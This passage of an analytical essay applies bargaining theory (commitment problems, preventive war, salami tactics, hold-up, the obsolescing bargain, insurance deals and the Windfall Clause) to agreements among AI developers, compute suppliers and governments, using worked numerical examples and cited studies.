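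The experiment varied the chance of another round and kept the shift in power the same, so it can't show how large a shift has to be to cause a breakdown. Letting some of the students make binding promises, which none could do here, would test more directly whether the inability to commit causes the breakdown. Still, *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) supports the main result. It used a separate model and laboratory experiment, and also found that people were more likely to choose risky conflict as the future became more important.

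Powell says the best statistical evidence from outside the laboratory comes from American state politics. A party that controls a legislature but expects to lose it can make its policies harder to change, for example by requiring agencies to follow elaborate procedures before changing a rule. Doing so also makes it harder for the party to adjust those policies itself. The political scientists de Figueiredo and Vanden Bergh found that Democrats were more likely to pass such procedural laws when they thought their control was temporary. De Figueiredo found a similar pattern in a study of which states gave their governors a line-item veto.

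Powell is cautious about applying this evidence outside legislatures. Power in a legislature can shift suddenly because a few seats decide who has the majority. It is less clear what would cause a sudden shift where no formal rule decides who has power, and AI development seems closer to that case.

*Putin's Preventive War* argues that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is consistent with this logic, and counts China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 as earlier preventive wars. Cases like these show that leaders do worry about future weakness. They are less useful for estimating how often such worries lead to war, because a list of wars leaves out the declining states that accepted their decline without fighting.

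### What acting now could mean in AI

Under the theory, a government or company counts as acting now if it accepts a loss to secure something that the rising party can't easily take back later. Several ordinary policy tools could do this.

Regulation is the closest match to the evidence from state politics. A government that expects a developer to become too influential to regulate might pass a rigid law this year, even if both sides would prefer a flexible agreement while the technology is changing. The harder the law is to repeal, the more it locks in. A voluntary testing agreement locks in very little, since the developer can leave once it no longer needs the government's goodwill.

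A government that seized a developer's models and data centres would secure more, but it would probably also waste more. It would get the chips and the current models, but it couldn't force the researchers to stay, and the seizure would presumably frighten investors in other companies. When more of the company's value depends on people who can leave, the government's lock-in payoff is lower and the surplus from a deal is larger.

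Export controls mostly target rival states. A government that refuses to sell advanced chips gives up sales, and some influence over a buyer that depends on those chips, to slow the buyer's progress. The benefit lasts until the buyer can make good enough chips itself, so export controls may delay a shift in power without preventing it.

A government can use these tools even when there is no commitment problem. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over the company's existing guardrails, and a government might put the same pressure on a company whose leverage wasn't growing. The theory applies if the government would stop in return for a generous offer it could fully trust, and the lack of that trust is the only obstacle.

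Between rival states, acting now could mean sabotage, cyberattacks or war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's explanations for war to a race for superintelligence. It argues that these explanations, especially the commitment problem, contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it.

The argument is plausible, but it depends a lot on how destructive the war would be. Suppose that war between two nuclear powers would leave each with a lock-in payoff of only 0.1, making the surplus from peace 0.8. Even if one of them expected its payoff to jump to 0.9 next year, the discounted rise would be 0.81 − 0.1 = 0.71, less than the surplus. The declining state could get as much as 0.19 by staying at peace and only 0.1 by fighting. Less destructive measures are more worrying on this reasoning. If a cyberattack on data centres could preserve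 most of a state's position while doing little damage, the surplus would be small, and a much smaller shift would be enough to break a deal.

A rival firm has milder options, such as buying up scarce computing capacity, cutting prices until the other firm runs short of money, or refusing to renew a supply contract. These may still be very wasteful. A cloud company that expected a developer to outgrow it might spend heavily on a competing model of its own, although both would have made more money by continuing to work together.

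The relevant measure in all these cases is how much the rising party could secure alone, which can differ greatly from how fast its models or revenue improve. Anthropic's revenue, for instance, has grown enormously without clearly strengthening the company's position against Amazon.

### Courts and repeated dealings between firms

Powell's condition assumes that nobody can enforce a promise about the future. Firms can usually sue each other, which states can't do, so the condition is probably too pessimistic for an ordinary commercial contract.

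A promise can be credible even if a court would enforce only part of it. In the example where the rising party's payoff jumps to 0.6, suppose a court would make it pay 0.16 in damages for breaking the deal next year. Breaking the deal would then leave it with 0.44, so it can credibly promise to settle for that amount. The declining party can now get about 0.60 from the deal, just enough to stop it from acting alone. Anthropic's agreement to pay Amazon for any shortfall in its minimum spending works roughly this way, because Anthropic would still owe the money if it left early.

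Courts help least with promises when the loss from breaking them is hard to value in money. A judge can add up unpaid invoices more easily than estimate what a supplier loses if a developer gives it late or grudging access to a new model. A company also can't pay damages that exceed its assets. And a strong party can keep to the contract while withholding help that the contract never mentioned, until the other side agrees to new terms.

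Powell uses contract disputes to illustrate the problem states face when no one can enforce their agreements. Two firms can save legal costs by accepting binding arbitration, as long as each has about the same chance of winning as it would in court. But if the loser can ignore the ruling, arbitration achieves little. He makes the same argument about disputes over something that can't be divided. The parties could avoid the losses from fighting by drawing lots for it, with the same odds as they would have in a fight, but they don't because the loser might refuse to hand it over.

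Repeated dealings can replace courts when the balance of power is steady. A firm keeps its promises this year because it wants the other firm's cooperation next year. Powell notes that in a game that repeats without change, sufficiently patient players can always reach an efficient equilibrium. His condition can never hold in such a game, because it requires the discounted rise in one party's payoff to exceed the surplus. Each party's payoff is the same next period as it is now, so the discounted rise is zero or negative, and the surplus is never less than zero.

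Repeated dealings become a less reliable way to enforce promises once power is shifting. A party enforces an informal deal by punishing the other side for breaking it, and a declining party is losing its ability to punish. In de Figueiredo's model of two political parties, a party that is rarely in office can't deter its opponent from overturning its policies, so it benefits from entrenching them when it is in office. Similarly, a cloud company that supplies most of a developer's chips can punish a broken promise severely, but if its share falls to a tenth, the developer might hardly notice.

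A developer's reputation with other firms could still restrain it. If other suppliers see it abandon a commitment, they may ask for more money in advance, however weak the original supplier has become. This restraint is strongest if the breach is public and the developer still needs new suppliers.

Contracts between a developer and a government are only partly enforceable. A court can order the developer to pay, but the government may be able to change the law the contract depends on. A developer that expects to grow stronger can therefore make its promises more credible by accepting large penalties for breaking them. A government that expects to grow stronger may find it harder to reassure the developer.

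## Compute and model access as sources of future leverage

In practice, a deal is often the reason a developer grows stronger, though in the examples so far the developer did so with or without one. A developer that receives compute this year can use it to train a better model, and will probably have more customers and money when the contract comes up for renewal.

Suppose a developer and a cloud company can create 100 a year together for two years, with a separate deal each year. Without a deal, the cloud company could get 30 a year by renting its chips to someone else, and the developer could get 10 a year on its own. If they split the surplus of 60 equally, the developer gets 40 and the cloud company gets 60. Now suppose the compute the developer receives in year one would raise what it could get on its own in year two from 10 to 50. The surplus in year two would then be only 20, so the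 developer would get 60 and the cloud company would get 40, which is 20 less than if it had not signed in year one.

A cloud company that sees this coming will charge for it. A deal in year one raises the two-year total from 140 to 200, and an equal split of the extra 60 leaves the developer with 80 and the cloud company with 120. Since the developer will get 60 in year two, it can keep only 20 in year one:

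| | Developer (year one + year two) | Cloud company (year one + year two) |
|---|---|---|
| No deal in year one | 10 + 40 = 50 | 30 + 60 = 90 |
| Deal that ignores future leverage | 40 + 60 = 100 | 60 + 40 = 100 |
| Deal that prices it in | 20 + 60 = 80 | 80 + 40 = 120 |

The deal fails if the developer can't afford the higher price. If the developer could pay only 45 in year one, the cloud company would end up with 85 and would do better to refuse.

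Evaluation access changes leverage on both sides. Government staff who test a model learn which tests work and what to ask other developers. They keep that knowledge if the developer later withdraws access, and could use it to write stricter rules. The developer can tell customers that government experts examined its model before release, which is close to an endorsement. The two gains may not be equal. Testing knowledge goes out of date as models change, so a government may have to keep renewing its access. An endorsement is worth most when few developers have one, and by May 2026 all five major American developers had testing agreements.

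### Small concessions and sudden ones

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled this kind of problem with two states that repeatedly divide a territory. In each round, state 1 proposes a division and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes all the territory permanently, and the more territory a state holds, the more likely it is to win. A state that gives up land will therefore face a stronger opponent in later rounds.

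Fearon found that the states never fight, even over the first concession, if they can divide the territory as finely as they like, small changes in territory cause only small changes in the chance of winning, and neither state enjoys taking risks.

Suppose the whole territory yields 1 per round and δ is 0.9, so owning all of it forever is worth 10. Each state holds half, its chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and a war would reduce state 2's payoff by 1. If state 2 fights now, it can expect 5 − 1 = 4. Now suppose state 1 demands one percentage point of the territory. If state 2 gives way, it keeps 0.49 this round and can still fight next round with a 49% chance of winning, which would be worth 3.9 then and 3.51 today. Since 0.49 + 3.51 = 4, the same as fighting now, state 2 gives way. State 1 makes the same demand in the next round, and after 50 rounds state 2 has nothing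 left.

Fearon calls this pattern "salami tactics". If land had no military value, state 1 could demand ten percentage points at once and would then stop. State 2 resists more when land has military value, so state 1 needs ten rounds to gain as much.

Whether the concessions ever stop depends on how strongly territory affects the chance of winning. With the same costs and patience, if ten extra percentage points of territory add only five points to that chance, the concessions shrink over time and the border settles with state 1 holding 70% of the territory. If they add 20 points, the outcome depends on how much territory state 1 has at the start. It ends up with all of the territory if it starts with more than 40%, and with only 10% if it starts with less.

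If additional chips bring a developer smaller and smaller improvements, a compute supplier can concede some leverage at each renewal and still keep a decent position. But if a small advantage attracts the customers and money that fund a bigger one, the first few contracts matter far more. It isn't clear which case better describes AI development, and the answer may differ between companies and states.

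Salami tactics also require each concession to shift power only slightly. In Fearon's example of a concession that shifts power abruptly, a river separates the two halves of a territory worth 10, and a state with a foothold on the far bank would be certain to win a war. At the current border, state 1 has a 70% chance of winning, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 1. State 1 wants more land because it expects 7 − 1 = 6 from fighting but only 5 from keeping its half forever. State 2 expects only 3 − 1 = 2 from fighting. Both would prefer a permanent division that gave state 1 62% of the land, since they would get 6.2 and 3.8. But once state 1 had crossed the river, it could take the rest, leaving state 2 with less than 0.5 in total, so state 2 fights. As Powell pointed out, the mechanism is the same as in preventive war, although here the concession itself causes the power shift.

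Fearon shows that if territorial concessions have a minimum size, a patient enough state will refuse to make even one, because it would lose leverage permanently. The two states then go to war if one of them is dissatisfied enough to fight. Otherwise, the border stays where it is.

Handing over a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, may be the closest equivalent in AI to a single step that shifts leverage abruptly. A developer can sell the use of its model one query at a time, but a customer with the weights no longer needs the developer to run it. A delivery of chips could have a similar effect if it took a developer past some threshold, such as having AI systems that can do most of its research. In that case, leverage could jump even if compute grew steadily.

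### Bargaining over the power shift itself

If a coming shift in power would cause a fight, the rising side could offer to make the shift smaller. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, built a model in which two states negotiate over territory and, separately, over the military resources that determine who would win a war. He proved that in this model the states never fight, however large or fast the shift would otherwise be, because the rising state gives up enough resources now that it can't exploit its opponent later.

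This would remove the declining party's reason to act alone in the example where it could lock in 0.6 and the rising party's lock-in payoff was about to jump from 0.2 to 0.6. Suppose the jump depends on a weapons programme, and the rising party scraps it. Both lock-in payoffs then stay where they are, and an equal split of next year's surplus gives the declining party 0.7. That is worth 0.63 today, which is more than the 0.6 it could lock in alone. The rising party keeps this year's 0.1 and gets 0.3 from next year on, which together are worth 0.37 today. That is more than the 0.2 it could lock in alone, even though it has given up its chance to become strong.

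States have made bargains like this. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, which was on course to overtake Britain's navy, agreed to limits along with Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The deal involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, put French and German coal and steel under a common authority that could monitor production and fine members, so Germany's economy could grow without France having to fear a secret rearmament. The Community is probably the more useful precedent for AI, because it controlled an input to military power and left the rest of the economy alone.

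The cases show that such bargains are possible, but we can't tell from them how often states try to reach one and fail. Chadefaux suspects that we undercount the successes, because a state can quietly hold back to avoid alarming its neighbours without needing a treaty.

His proof depends on conditions that may not hold:

- Both sides know how strong each of them is and how their strength will change.
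- The rising side can give up the right amount of power. It can't do this with a capability that comes all at once, such as a first nuclear weapon.
- The things that give power are separate from the things the parties want for their own sake. Money and land are both. In that case a peaceful deal may not exist if the two sides value the future differently, because an impatient rising state won't give up enough today.
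- Giving up power to reassure one party does not leave the rising side too weak against another.
- Leaders can deliver what they promise. In 1930 there was an attempt to assassinate Japan's prime minister Hamaguchi, who had signed a follow-up to the Washington treaty that many on the right and in the army saw as treason.

The third and fourth conditions look especially hard to meet in AI. A developer uses chips both to serve paying customers and to train its next model, so giving up compute reduces its revenue as well as its future leverage. A developer that limits its training to reassure a government also becomes weaker against its rivals, unless they accept the same limit.

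AI inputs also differ in how easily the parties can divide them and check on them:

| Input | Can the parties trade it in small steps? | Can the other side check it? | Can the provider take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | Yes, by the chip or by the hour | Mostly, since large data centres are hard to hide | Yes, but the renter keeps the models it has trained |
| Chips sold outright | Yes | Less easily, especially after a resale | No |
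| Model weights | No, because one copy is enough | Poorly, because a copy is easy to hide | No |
| Algorithms and know-how | Only roughly | Poorly | No |
| Evaluation access | Yes, by depth and duration | Yes, since the developer grants it | Yes, but the evaluator keeps what it has learned |

Compute is the best candidate for the kind of bargain Chadefaux describes, and model weights and know-how are the worst. He argues that intangible strengths matter less than they seem to, because they mostly multiply material ones. For example, a brilliant strategy is of little use without an army. His formula multiplies material capabilities by intangible ones, each raised to an exponent, with the two exponents adding up to one. If the exponents are equal, the parties can offset any rise in one capability by cutting the other.

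A developer whose algorithms became four times as efficient would have to cut its compute to a quarter of its former level to keep its capabilities from growing. A fixed cap on compute would therefore become looser every year as algorithms improved, and the parties could tighten it correctly only if they could measure that improvement, which developers have every reason to keep secret.

### Who will build a data centre for one customer?

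A deal can also shift leverage by requiring one party to build something. Suppose a supplier would have to spend 60 on a data centre that is worthless to anyone but one developer, and the two could then create 100 together. The project is worth doing because it yields 40 more than it costs. But the supplier can't recover the 60 once it is spent, so if the two start bargaining at that point, both have a disagreement payoff of zero. An equal split then gives the supplier 50, which is 10 less than it spent, so a supplier that foresees this won't build.

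This is the hold-up problem. The developer loses too, because it would rather pay a fair price than have no data centre, but it can't be trusted to pay that price later unless something compels it to. Several arrangements would solve the problem:

| Arrangement | Supplier's profit | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing agreed beforehand | 50 − 60 = −10, so it doesn't build | 0, since there is no data centre |
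| They fix a price of 80 beforehand | 80 − 60 = 20 | 100 − 80 = 20 |
| The developer pays 20 of the cost in advance | 50 + 20 − 60 = 10 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| The supplier could rent the data centre to others for 30 | 30 + 35 − 60 = 5 | 35 |

In the last row, the supplier builds even without a contract, because its disagreement payoff is now 30 and it gets half of the remaining 70 on top of that. Any alternative use worth at least 20 would be enough. A supplier therefore has good reason to prefer a general-purpose data centre, even if a specialised one would create somewhat more value. If the developer needs a specialised one, take-or-pay clauses or equity stakes can protect the supplier.

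Developers can face hold-up too. A developer that spends a year adapting its software to one company's chips loses that work if it switches, and the chip company may know this when it sets the next price.

### What happened to oil companies

Governments can hold up foreign investors in the same way. Raymond Vernon described the pattern in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) calls his account the best-known model of relations between multinational companies and host governments. At first the company has more bargaining power, because it can invest elsewhere and the government wants its money and expertise. Once the company has built a mine or an oil field, it can't move the asset. The government can then demand higher taxes or part ownership, so the original bargain becomes obsolete.

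The Sakhalin-II gas project in Russia is a textbook case, according to *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2022). In December 2006 the Russian government was about to force Shell to give up its controlling stake, officially because of environmental damage.

*Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) examined oil nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. Both results held after controlling for lasting differences between countries, so they don't just reflect some countries being more prone to nationalise. An earlier version of the data, which the economists summarised for VoxEU, included 73 nationalisations between 1960 and 2002. Most took place in the 1970s,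 and nationalisations almost disappeared when oil prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s.

A government's wish for more money when oil is expensive does not fully explain why it would seize the company. State-run fields tend to produce less, and a tax that rose with the oil price would give the government more money without driving out the investor. The economists argue that no outside authority can enforce such a tax agreement, because the government is both a party to it and its enforcer. Only the prospect of future revenue restrains the government, and when prices are high enough, the immediate gain from seizing the company is worth more.

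This fits Vernon's theory but doesn't fully test it, because the study explains when governments use their leverage over companies that have already invested but doesn't measure how much that leverage grew after the companies built. Mahdavi (2014) adds that nationalising becomes easier for a government once others have done it, so some of the governments that nationalised in the 1970s may have been imitating others.

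A change in enforcement provides better evidence on how companies respond. Until the late 1960s, the United States, Britain and France were willing to use military force to protect their companies' contracts abroad, and then they largely stopped. In *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement*, Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2026) used data on 7,450 oil and gas fields and found that companies from those three powers then began to delay production and tax payments by about three years on average in countries with weak institutions. The delays did not grow for companies from other rich countries, or in places with strong institutions.

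When a company delays, more of the benefits remain in the future, and the government can get them only by continuing to cooperate. Paltseva and her co-authors roughly estimate that the delays cost each country over $1 billion a year in revenue, although governments still gained overall because their share of the profits rose by 20 percentage points. Toews and Troya-Martinez think that delayed contracts partly explain why governments expropriated fewer than 5% of foreign-owned firms in developing countries between 1960 and 1976.

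A compute supplier could do something similar by building a data centre in stages and starting each stage only after the developer has paid for the previous one. The milestones in Amazon's financing for Anthropic already limit how much Amazon has at risk at any one time.

### Why AI developers are harder to trap

Like oil wells, data centres can't be moved once they are built, and this is the feature that matters most for Vernon's theory. But a developer can copy its model to another country and run it there, and its researchers can leave. A host government therefore gains more leverage over the company that owns the data centre than over the developer that rents it.

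The models and chips a government could seize also lose value faster than an oil field does. An oil field may produce for more than 30 years, but better models and chips soon make the current ones less valuable. A government that wants the next generation needs the developer and its suppliers to keep cooperating, which should make it more cautious about breaking a deal.

When compute is scarce and expensive, a supplier can easily find another tenant, so a developer has less power to force it to accept worse terms. But high prices also give a government more to gain from seizing the data centre, just as high oil prices increase the gain from seizing oil fields.

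In some agreements the roles are reversed. A government agency that trains its staff on one developer's model and builds its procedures around that model has made an investment it can't recover. The developer can then ask for better terms at renewal, so the government loses its early advantage.

Developers also face obstacles when moving to another compute supplier. A developer can copy a model far more easily than it can find enough chips elsewhere to serve its customers, especially while compute is scarce. Export controls could also stop it from taking the model to some countries. A developer can therefore threaten to leave most credibly when it already has spare capacity with another supplier.

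## Bargaining before anyone knows who will lead

In the two-year contract, both sides knew who would be stronger in year two. Rival developers or governments usually can't be sure which of them will lead in AI in five years. This uncertainty can give them a reason to sign early, because each can insure the other against falling behind.

Suppose two rivals will end up with 100 between them. Without a deal, the one that leads will get 90 and the other will get 10, and both think the odds are even. Each can expect 50 on average, but a risk-averse party would rather have a certain 50. Economists often model this by valuing a payoff at its square root, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. The average of √90 and √10 is √40, so the gamble is worth a certain 40 to each rival. An equal split gives each of them 50, so both are better off.

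Once the two sides know who leads, they have nothing to gain from a deal. The leader refuses anything below 90, and the other side has no reason to accept less than 10. The total is still 100, but these minimums now take up all of it, so the surplus has dropped from 20 to zero.

The surplus disappears gradually as the odds become more lopsided. If both rivals agree that A's chance of leading is p, the surplus is 80 × p × (1 − p):

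| A's chance of leading | Least A will accept | Least B will accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 70% | 57.6 | 25.6 | 16.8 |
| 90% | 78.4 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 90 | 10 | 0 |

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) bases its case for early deals mainly on this uncertainty about who will lead. It considers agreements made before an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI rapidly speeds up its own progress. Its main example is a deal between the United States and China to share future resources. The example assumes that without a deal the winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1, and that each country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally. At even odds, each country would value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give it 5,000. Both countries would still accept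 an equal split if one of them had a 90% chance of winning, but at 95% the likely winner would refuse.

Forethought also shows that waiting destroys value on average, even when one side is already ahead. The rivals' shared estimate of the odds today is the average of what they might believe tomorrow, so they can't expect news to make the odds more even. In the example with 100 units, suppose next year's news will move the odds from even to 70–30 one way or the other. If the rivals wait for the news and then divide the surplus equally, one will get 66 and the other 34. Today, an even chance of 66 or 34 is worth about 48.7 to each of them, less than the 50 they could each have by signing now. The side that is ahead may still want to hold out, but the other can offer it better terms to sign, using some of the value that waiting would destroy.

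This argument depends on the parties being risk-averse. A party that values every unit equally considers the original gamble worth 50 and gains nothing from insurance. The argument is probably stronger for states than for companies, because investors who own shares in several AI companies may not care much which one wins, whereas a government that fears domination by a rival presumably cares a lot.

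Parties can also insure each other against uncertainty about the size of the total. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob have even odds of each owning 100 units or each owning 10, and only Bob is risk-averse. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 if the total is large, and she agrees to pay him 8 if it is small. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66, and the guaranteed amount that Bob would value as much as his gamble rises from about 32 to 35.5. A developer with little cash might want this kind of deal with a richer supplier.

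### When both sides expect to win

Rivals can fail to reach a deal if both are too optimistic about leading. Suppose each puts its own chance of leading at 70%. Each then expects 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 10 = 66 without a deal, so together they would need 132, but only 100 is available. Risk aversion lowers the least each would accept to 57.6, but the total of 115.2 is still too much. With the same risk aversion, a deal is possible until each rival puts its own chance above about 62%.

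In *Bargaining Without a Common Prior*, the economist Muhamet Yildiz showed that optimism alone does not explain why negotiations drag on. In his model, the parties are optimistic about their chances of making the offers, and who makes the offers determines their shares of a later deal.

Imagine two parties bargaining over a total that shrinks by 30% each round and is worth nothing after the last one. Each is certain that it will make every remaining offer. If there are only two rounds, each expects to take everything in the second, which is worth 0.7 now. The claims add up to 1.4, so they can't agree in the first round. With four rounds, they agree at once:

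| Round | What each party expects from waiting, as a share of the current total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | Whoever makes the offer takes everything |
| 3 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.70 | No deal, because the claims add up to 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.49 | A deal, with 0.51 for whoever makes the offer |
| 1 | 0.7 × 0.51 = 0.36 | A deal, because the claims add up to only 0.71 |

In round two, each party knows that the other will be just as stubborn in round three, so waiting means losing two rounds of value. Even very optimistic parties have so little to gain from waiting that they prefer to settle. Yildiz proved more generally that parties agree immediately if they will stay optimistic for long enough.

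The result doesn't apply to rivals who each expect to lead. Yildiz points out that a party may also be optimistic about what it can get without a deal, and may then wait for that outcome however stubborn the other side is. A developer is in this position if it expects that in two years it will no longer need an agreement.

Delay also returns if the parties expect to learn. Yildiz (2004) explains in *Waiting to Persuade* that a party sure that its position is strong must also expect events to confirm this. It waits for the other side to see the evidence and give in, while the other side, also sure of its own position, waits for the first to do the same.

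Suppose, in his model, that each party starts out believing it will make 70% of the offers, as firmly as if it had already seen ten rounds and made the offer in seven of them. Both revise their estimates as they see who actually makes the offers. If their patience, δ, is 0.95, they settle in the first round. If it is 0.99, they settle in the eighth, by which time they have lost about 7% of the value. They still disagree at that point, since their estimates of their own chances add up to about 124%, down from 140%, but they settle because neither expects the other to change its mind much more.

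Parties negotiating AI agreements may be especially prone to this kind of delay, since they learn something about who is ahead from each new model. A developer that expects its next release to impress a government has a reason to postpone talks until after the release, and so does a government that expects the release to disappoint. Sharing forecasts and test results before the talks start could help, because the parties would have less to learn by waiting.

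It is less certain how much optimism matters in real disputes. Yildiz cites a study of labour negotiations by Farber and Bazerman, who concluded that optimism could not explain how often the two sides settled before arbitration.

### Why optimists wait for elections and deadlines

A party that expects to gain power next year will wait only if it can turn that power into better terms. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* (Simsek and Yildiz, 2016) argues that its ability to do so depends on how long the new balance of power will last.

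In one bargaining model, both parties can see who is stronger now, and power changes only after important events. Suppose an event at a known date will fix the balance of power for good, and each party expects to have three-quarters of the power afterwards. If a dollar on that date is worth more than two-thirds of a dollar today, each expects waiting to be worth more than 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of the money today. No deal today can give both parties more than half, so they wait for the event and then split the money according to who turned out stronger.

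Elections often have this effect. The political scientist David Mayhew found that American Congresses between 1947 and 1990 passed 25% fewer important laws on average in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after one. Simsek and Yildiz also checked whether Congress passes even fewer when the president can't run again, as their model predicts. It did in their data, but the sample was small and the result was not statistically significant.

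Deadlines work in much the same way, because power has little time to change between the last offer and the deadline. On 31 July 2011, American party leaders agreed to raise the limit on government debt, three days before the Treasury would have defaulted. A testing agreement with a fixed expiry date could therefore encourage both sides to leave its renewal until the last week. In an earlier version of their paper, Simsek and Yildiz suggest making a deadline's date less certain, which weakens the incentive to wait.

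The earlier version also has a formula for how much a party's current power counts towards its share when important events arrive at random:

weight on current power = r / (r + λ + yλ)

Here r is the rate at which the parties discount the future, λ is the average number of events a year that can reset the balance of power, and y is the amount by which the parties' long-run estimates of their own power add up to more than 100%. If r is 0.1 and y is 0.4, current power has a weight of about 3% when there are two such events a year, and about 42% when there is one every ten years.

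A new model is therefore a poor reason to postpone a deal if a rival will probably overtake it in six months. Parties are more tempted to wait for an election or a law that will settle their positions for years. The hardest case is probably a race in which both sides believe the first to reach some level of AI will lead permanently. Insurance against losing would be most valuable in such a race, but if each side also expects to win, both have the strongest reason to wait.

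### What developers learn first

A developer usually knows how its unreleased model performs before any government does, and this can ruin an insurance deal even if nobody is too optimistic.

Suppose the two rivals for the 90 are a developer and a government. The developer has just learned from an unreleased model whether its chance of leading is 90% or 10%. The government doesn't know which, and considers both equally likely. If the government proposes an equal split, a developer with a 90% chance will refuse, because it wants at least 78.4. Only a developer with a 10% chance will accept, and the government would then be giving up its own 90% chance of leading, worth 78.4 to it, in return for 50. The government can foresee this, so it doesn't make the offer.

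Both sides would have agreed to split the gains equally the day before the developer saw the results. An insurance deal therefore has to be signed before the developers learn who is ahead, which may be months before the public does. If a developer suddenly wants to share the gains, the other side should suspect that it may have learned it is behind.

Private information also changes the timing of ordinary commercial offers. *Bargaining with evolving private information* (Ortner, 2023) studies a seller whose cost of supplying a product can fall from high to low at any time. Only the seller can see this happen, and only the buyer knows how much it values the product. A developer selling model access to a government agency might be in this position, because it knows before the agency does when a new model has become cheaper to run.

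A seller whose cost has just fallen is tempted to act as though it were still high. Suppose it could sell immediately at a low price of 20, or ask for 60 for one more round and fall back on 20 in the next. With a δ of 0.9, a sale at 20 next round is worth 18 now. If its cost has fallen to zero and the buyer accepts the high price with probability q, pretending pays off when:

60q + 18(1 − q) > 20

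That is true if q is above about 5%. The high price is a believable sign of high costs only if the buyer rarely accepts it. In the equilibria that Ortner studies, the price therefore starts high and comes down slowly, with few sales until the cost falls. The seller then drops the price and the two sides trade quickly.

The delay wastes value even when both sides know a deal would benefit them. In a version of Ortner's model where the buyer can see the seller's costs, the waste disappears if the parties can make offers often enough, but the seller earns less. Outside evaluators who could verify a developer's costs might therefore speed up its deals, but the developer would have a commercial reason to keep the evaluators out.

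The result applies less directly to safety agreements. There, the developer hides how much it would lose by accepting a limit, and that loss may grow as its models improve, whereas costs in Ortner's model only fall. The developer would be similarly tempted to misreport, but the pattern of offers could be quite different.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits they earn from transformative AI. They would sign before any of them has made that much, when the promise costs little because each company considers such profits unlikely.

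The original purpose was to share the wealth more fairly. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found that it could also make an AI race safer. They started from a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which companies can develop AI faster by taking fewer precautions. The winner's level of safety is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. If the companies know each other's capabilities, then:

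winner's safety = its lead / enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Enmity measures how bad a company considers a rival's victory, from 0 (it doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster). The clause lowers enmity because the losers value some of what the winner gives away.

Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader's advantage is 0.3. The companies then agree that the winner will donate half of its profits to causes that they value at 80% of what the money would be worth to them:

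| | No clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Effective enmity | 1 | 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 |
| Chance of avoiding a disaster | 30% | 54% |
| Leader's payoff | 0.30 | 0.9 × 0.54 = 0.49 |
| Other company's payoff | 0 | 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.22 |

Here even a company that knows it is ahead wants to sign, although the known leader in the insurance example refused every deal. The clause reduces the risk of a disaster that would hurt the leader too, so it increases the total to be divided, whereas the insurance deal only divided a fixed total. The leader would refuse only if its advantage were above 0.9, because it could then win quite safely without the clause.

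Bova and colleagues found that companies benefit from joining in a wide range of cases, most of all when the race is dangerous. They also found that companies rarely want to withdraw when they learn each other's capabilities, and they take this as evidence that early pledges would be credible.

The model is evidence about only part of the problem. The companies in it learn who is ahead while the race is still on, when the clause still makes them safer. Once one of them has won and avoided disaster, the donation only costs it money. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might by then be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. This is the commitment problem again, and the model calculates the benefits on the assumption that the winner will pay.

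In their design, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, which protects each company from being the only one bound by it. But any one company can block the agreement by refusing to sign, and it might do so to demand better terms.

### Signing while knowing so little

The main objection to early deals is that people sign them when they know the least about what they are agreeing to. They may not know how valuable future resources will be, or what they will want to do with them. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s as a warning. The government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, but most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares. They sold their vouchers almost immediately for tiny sums, and a small group of insiders ended up very rich.

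Some uncertainty about who will lead makes a sharing agreement possible. The country that ends up leading will wish it had not promised to share, but that doesn't show the promise was unwise, just as a family whose house never burns down loses money on insurance but wasn't wrong to buy it. Refusing to sign is also a gamble, because a country that falls behind may later have nothing to bargain with.

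That answers only the regrets of people who understood the odds. It doesn't help someone who misjudged what they were giving up, as the Russian voucher holders did. Forethought suggests several safeguards for this:

- Only people who can show that they understand a deal may enter it.
- A court, or an AI model that the parties have agreed on, can cancel a deal if its terms were clearly unwise given what people could have known at the time.
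- Nobody may commit more than a fixed share of their future resources, such as 10%.
- Rules limit what the winner can do with the resources, for example by forbidding weapons.

The cancellation rule seems the easiest to abuse. Whoever loses the gamble will want to call it an honest mistake, and Forethought leaves open how a judge would tell one from the other. Expiry dates may help countries to sign an agreement when they don't know what is at stake. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, may have benefited in this way, because its signatories didn't know what Antarctica was worth. But if two AI powers know that they will renegotiate in 20 years, they may spend that time racing to be the stronger side when talks resume.

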